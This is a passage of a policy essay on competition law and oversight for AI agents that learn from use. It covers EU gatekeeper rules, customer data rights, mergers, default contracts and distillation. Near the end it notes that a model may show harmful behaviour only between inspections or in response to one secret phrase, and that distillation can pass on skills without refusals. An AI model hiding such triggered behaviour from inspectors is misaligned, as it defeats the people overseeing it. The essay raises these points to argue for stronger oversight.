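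Without the law, the impatient entrant would never have challenged the incumbent, and customers would have paid 3 above cost forever. The law therefore makes them better off by 3 in every period from the second on. Data sharing helps customers most where rivals have already given up. While several well-funded labs are still selling cheaply to win work, data sharing could reduce the competition that benefits customers now.

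### Whether AI chatbots will have to share

The EU's rule under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) gives chatbot providers access to Google's data, but the DMA does not yet require any of them to share their own chatbot data with rivals. The European Commission can impose duties on an AI supplier only if it designates one of the supplier's products as a type of service listed in the law. ICLE, a law and economics research center, argues that a supplier whose AI product fits none of these types stays outside the law, however large it becomes.

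In April 2026 the Commission decided that the DMA didn't need amending, but said it would assess whether some AI services are "virtual assistants," a category the DMA already lists. *AI assistants face EU review for possible 'gatekeeper' designation* (Crofts, 2026) reports that by June large technology companies were telling officials how many people used their assistants. The DMA's definition covers software that responds to requests by providing access to other services or controlling devices. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* notes that ChatGPT may or may not fit this definition. An agent that books taxis or files invoices would fit more easily.

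On August 31 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI now has to assess risks, reduce them and undergo independent audits. It doesn't have to give competitors its data. ChatGPT's classification would also matter under the DMA, because only search engines have to share search data with rivals. A virtual assistant would have other duties, such as letting users move their data.

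### Limits on learning from customers

A law could require AI suppliers to get each customer's permission before training on that customer's work. Suppliers then couldn't pool what their agents would have learned from customers who refused. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires gatekeepers, the large platforms it regulates, to get users' consent before combining their personal data across services, and the European Commission reports that a significant share of users have refused.

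The DMA also bars gatekeepers from using business customers' private data to compete with them. Amazon made a similar promise to the Commission in 2022, after an investigation into its use of outside sellers' data. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a supplier from using what its agents had learned from accountants to open a competing accounting firm. This rule would be harder to enforce, because Amazon can keep sellers' data away from its retail managers, but once accountants' corrections have changed a shared model, any accounting firm the supplier opens will use those corrections.

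Privacy rules can also strengthen the leader. Hagiu and Wright point out that when customers withhold data, an entrant learns more slowly, while an incumbent that has already learned all it needs loses nothing. In the earlier example of two AI suppliers, the leader's cost rose from 64 to 94 percent of the follower's after each had done 12 million more tasks. If the suppliers could learn from only a quarter of those tasks, the leader's cost would rise to only 84 percent of the follower's.

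A rule that applied only to the leader could avoid this. But the top-ranked model changed within weeks in late 2026, so a threshold based on how much work a supplier's agents do would be more stable than one based on model quality. Under such a rule, the agents used by the leader's customers would improve more slowly.

### Mergers and exclusive deals

A leader that buys its closest rival gains that rival's records and removes the customers' alternative. Hiring most of a start-up's staff can have much the same effect without a formal takeover. Britain's competition authority examined Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team in 2024 and decided that it counted as a merger, but cleared it. Treating such hiring as a merger gives regulators a way to review these deals before they have to undo one.

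Undoing them later is difficult. US agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up big technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. In the latest, a judge declined to make Google sell its advertising technology businesses. Vaheesan (2026) objects in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that both judges in the Google cases found illegal conduct but left the company with its "dangerous competitive weapons." Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in court.

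Strict merger rules also have a drawback, because founders and investors take more risks if they can sell a company that falls behind. Investments by large companies can also support competition. Google's stake in Anthropic makes the two less independent of each other, but Google's money helped Anthropic become a rival.

Exclusive deals matter most for consumers' personal assistants, since many people keep whichever one came with their phone. Mehta's final judgment requires Google to renegotiate its contracts every year if they make its search engine or AI app the default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025). Google can still pay to be the default. Federal and state officials want the appeals court to be tougher on such payments. Without that, the states say, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's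 anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

Annual contracts would do less to protect competition between learning agents. A phone maker could choose a different assistant after a year, but by then the first one would have learned about the phone maker's users. The EU addresses a different obstacle, rivals' limited access to Android features. From July 2027, Google has to let rival assistants on Android phones respond to voice commands and carry out tasks in apps, as its own assistant can, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). This would give rivals customers and experience.

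### Copying, open models and public computing

American courts and the US Copyright Office require copyrighted works to have a human author, so suppliers can't rely much on copyright to stop distillation and depend mostly on contracts and technical defenses. A legislature could void contract terms that stop a customer from training a new agent on its old agent's work, while still letting suppliers block people who open thousands of fake accounts.

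EU software law has made a similar distinction since 1991. A lawful user may take a program apart to make other software work with it, even if the license forbids this, but may not use what they learn to write a near copy. This would be harder to enforce for AI, since a rival could pay customers for their agents' work and use it to copy the agents' skills. And if anyone could copy a skill soon after an agent learned it, suppliers would have less reason to pay for the learning.

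Governments can also make it easier to release open-weight models. The EU's AI Act excuses their developers from some documentation duties unless the models pose systemic risks. New suppliers can build on open models, but they still need a flow of new work for their agents to learn from.

Public computing centers would help rivals that have good methods but too few chips. The US National AI Research Resource, which has run as a pilot since 2024, gives researchers access to computers, data and models. The EU's AI Factories open public supercomputers to start-ups. These programs are very small compared with the leading labs. In 2023 a US government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on the American program over six years, whereas Anthropic alone has about $70.7 billion in commitments due within 12 months.

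A government might do more to keep the market open by buying agents from several suppliers, because the suppliers would earn revenue and their agents would also gain experience. But officials using the second-best agent would get worse service, and each agency would have to teach its own agent.

### When one bloc tries to hold back another

In Sytsma's RAND model, a trailing bloc of countries tries to slow a leading bloc whose income has reached five times its own. Under "full-stack denial," the trailing bloc restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains. This is a numerical test of intervention, but not of competition law, which normally leaves a leader free to improve and tries to stop it from shutting others out.

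The medium-strength version cuts by 20 percent both the amount the leader learns from deployment, β, and the share of income that it turns into hardware, μ. It also makes the technology gap close faster by 0.04 a year and the hardware gap by 0.02, and tightens the limits on deployment when hardware is scarce. Suppose both gaps close at 0.15 a year, β is 0.2 and μ is 0.07. Without intervention, the lead grows because

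βμ = 0.014, which is more than a(c − μ) = 0.15 × 0.08 = 0.012

After the intervention, the same comparison is

0.16 × 0.056 ≈ 0.009, which is less than 0.19 × 0.114 ≈ 0.022

The lead then starts to shrink. But if research reinforces itself, the technology gap might be growing by 10 percent a year on its own, and subtracting 4 percentage points would still leave it growing by 6 percent.

Sytsma reran the cases in which the leader would have reached 100 times the follower's income within 20 years, and counted how many no longer did.

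| Intervention at a fivefold gap | 100-fold gap avoided without self-reinforcing research | 100-fold gap avoided with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak full-stack denial | 30.1% | 3.0% |
| Medium full-stack denial | 67.5% | 6.2% |
| Strong full-stack denial | 92.8% | 11.5% |
| Medium ecosystem containment | 14.5% | 0.6% |

Ecosystem containment means limiting where the leader can sell, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The results without self-reinforcing research come from only about 80 runs, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Some of the avoided gaps may only have been delayed beyond the 20-year limit.

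Sytsma concludes that acting early can matter more than acting forcefully. When research was self-reinforcing, strong denial prevented a 100-fold gap in about a quarter of cases if it began early, roughly twice as many as if it began at a fivefold gap. Without self-reinforcing research, strong denial worked about as well across a range of early starting points, so a government unsure about the danger could wait somewhat longer.

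### Where competition and safety conflict

Some of the skills that rivals would most like to copy are dangerous. An agent that has tested the security of thousands of companies might know how to break into many others. Sharing its records would give rivals the same knowledge, and releasing an open-weight model trained on those records would make it available to everyone. A student model can also acquire a skill through distillation without learning when to refuse to use it.

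Regulators could allow access only to suppliers that pass security audits, as the EU does for search data, or exclude records that come from sensitive fields. But useful and harmful skills overlap, since an agent that can repair a security flaw can probably also exploit it. Restrictions would also favor large rivals, which can afford secure facilities more easily than start-ups can.

Learning from use also gives labs a reason to release models early. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June. If models learned mainly from customers, Anthropic would have missed four months of experience. On the aircraft learning curve, a supplier whose experience doubles every year cuts its costs by about 7 percent in that time. A rival with a worse model could use the delay to catch up, so a lab would feel pressure to shorten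 its safety tests.

Rules that help followers would reduce the pressure to release early. If a lab could obtain some of its rivals' lessons, or win customers who brought their records with them, it would lose less by releasing a model a few months late. A compulsory waiting period for every lab would also reduce the advantage of going first. If the labs agreed on one among themselves, competition authorities might treat the agreement as illegal cooperation, so a government would probably have to impose the waiting period or permit the agreement.

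### Inspecting a model that changes every day

Many proposals for AI safety rules assume that a developer finishes a model, tests it and then releases it. Patel argues that the release will stop being a meaningful milestone once a model changes every day, and prefers monthly or quarterly inspections. A product on Cursor's five-hour schedule could go through about 440 versions in a quarter. If a harmful change could happen at any time, inspectors would find it about six weeks later on average if they came quarterly, and about two weeks later if they came monthly.

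Inspections could also miss harmful behavior that appears only between visits or in response to one secret phrase. Inspectors would need a copy of each version and a record of what went into each update, so they could find when a problem began and return customers to an earlier model. Large changes should probably trigger an immediate test. An inspection program costing $4 million a year would hardly affect Anthropic, but would take 40 percent of the revenue of a start-up that earned $10 million.

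The United States is about to try outside audits. On December 3, 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could require companies to keep old versions of their models and retest after updates. If they cover only a model's state at release, they will suit today's products much better than agents that learn on the job.

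Patel opposes locking in safety rules now because nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year, and early rules could preserve an outdated approach. But waiting is also risky, because court cases can take years. The US government sued Google over search in 2020, and in May 2026 the resulting data sharing was still months away. If one AI supplier's lead began to reinforce itself, its rivals could close before a case that slow finished.

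Patel's objection is strongest against rules that prescribe particular tests or assume a particular kind of model. It is weaker against a customer's right to its own records, which would be useful whether agents learned through notes or weights. Legislators could adopt that right immediately and draft a data-sharing duty that could begin later, if one supplier did most of the work in a field for several years and customers rarely moved to its rivals. Regulators would need figures on how much work each supplier's agents do and how often customers leave, which they could start collecting before any supplier dominates.
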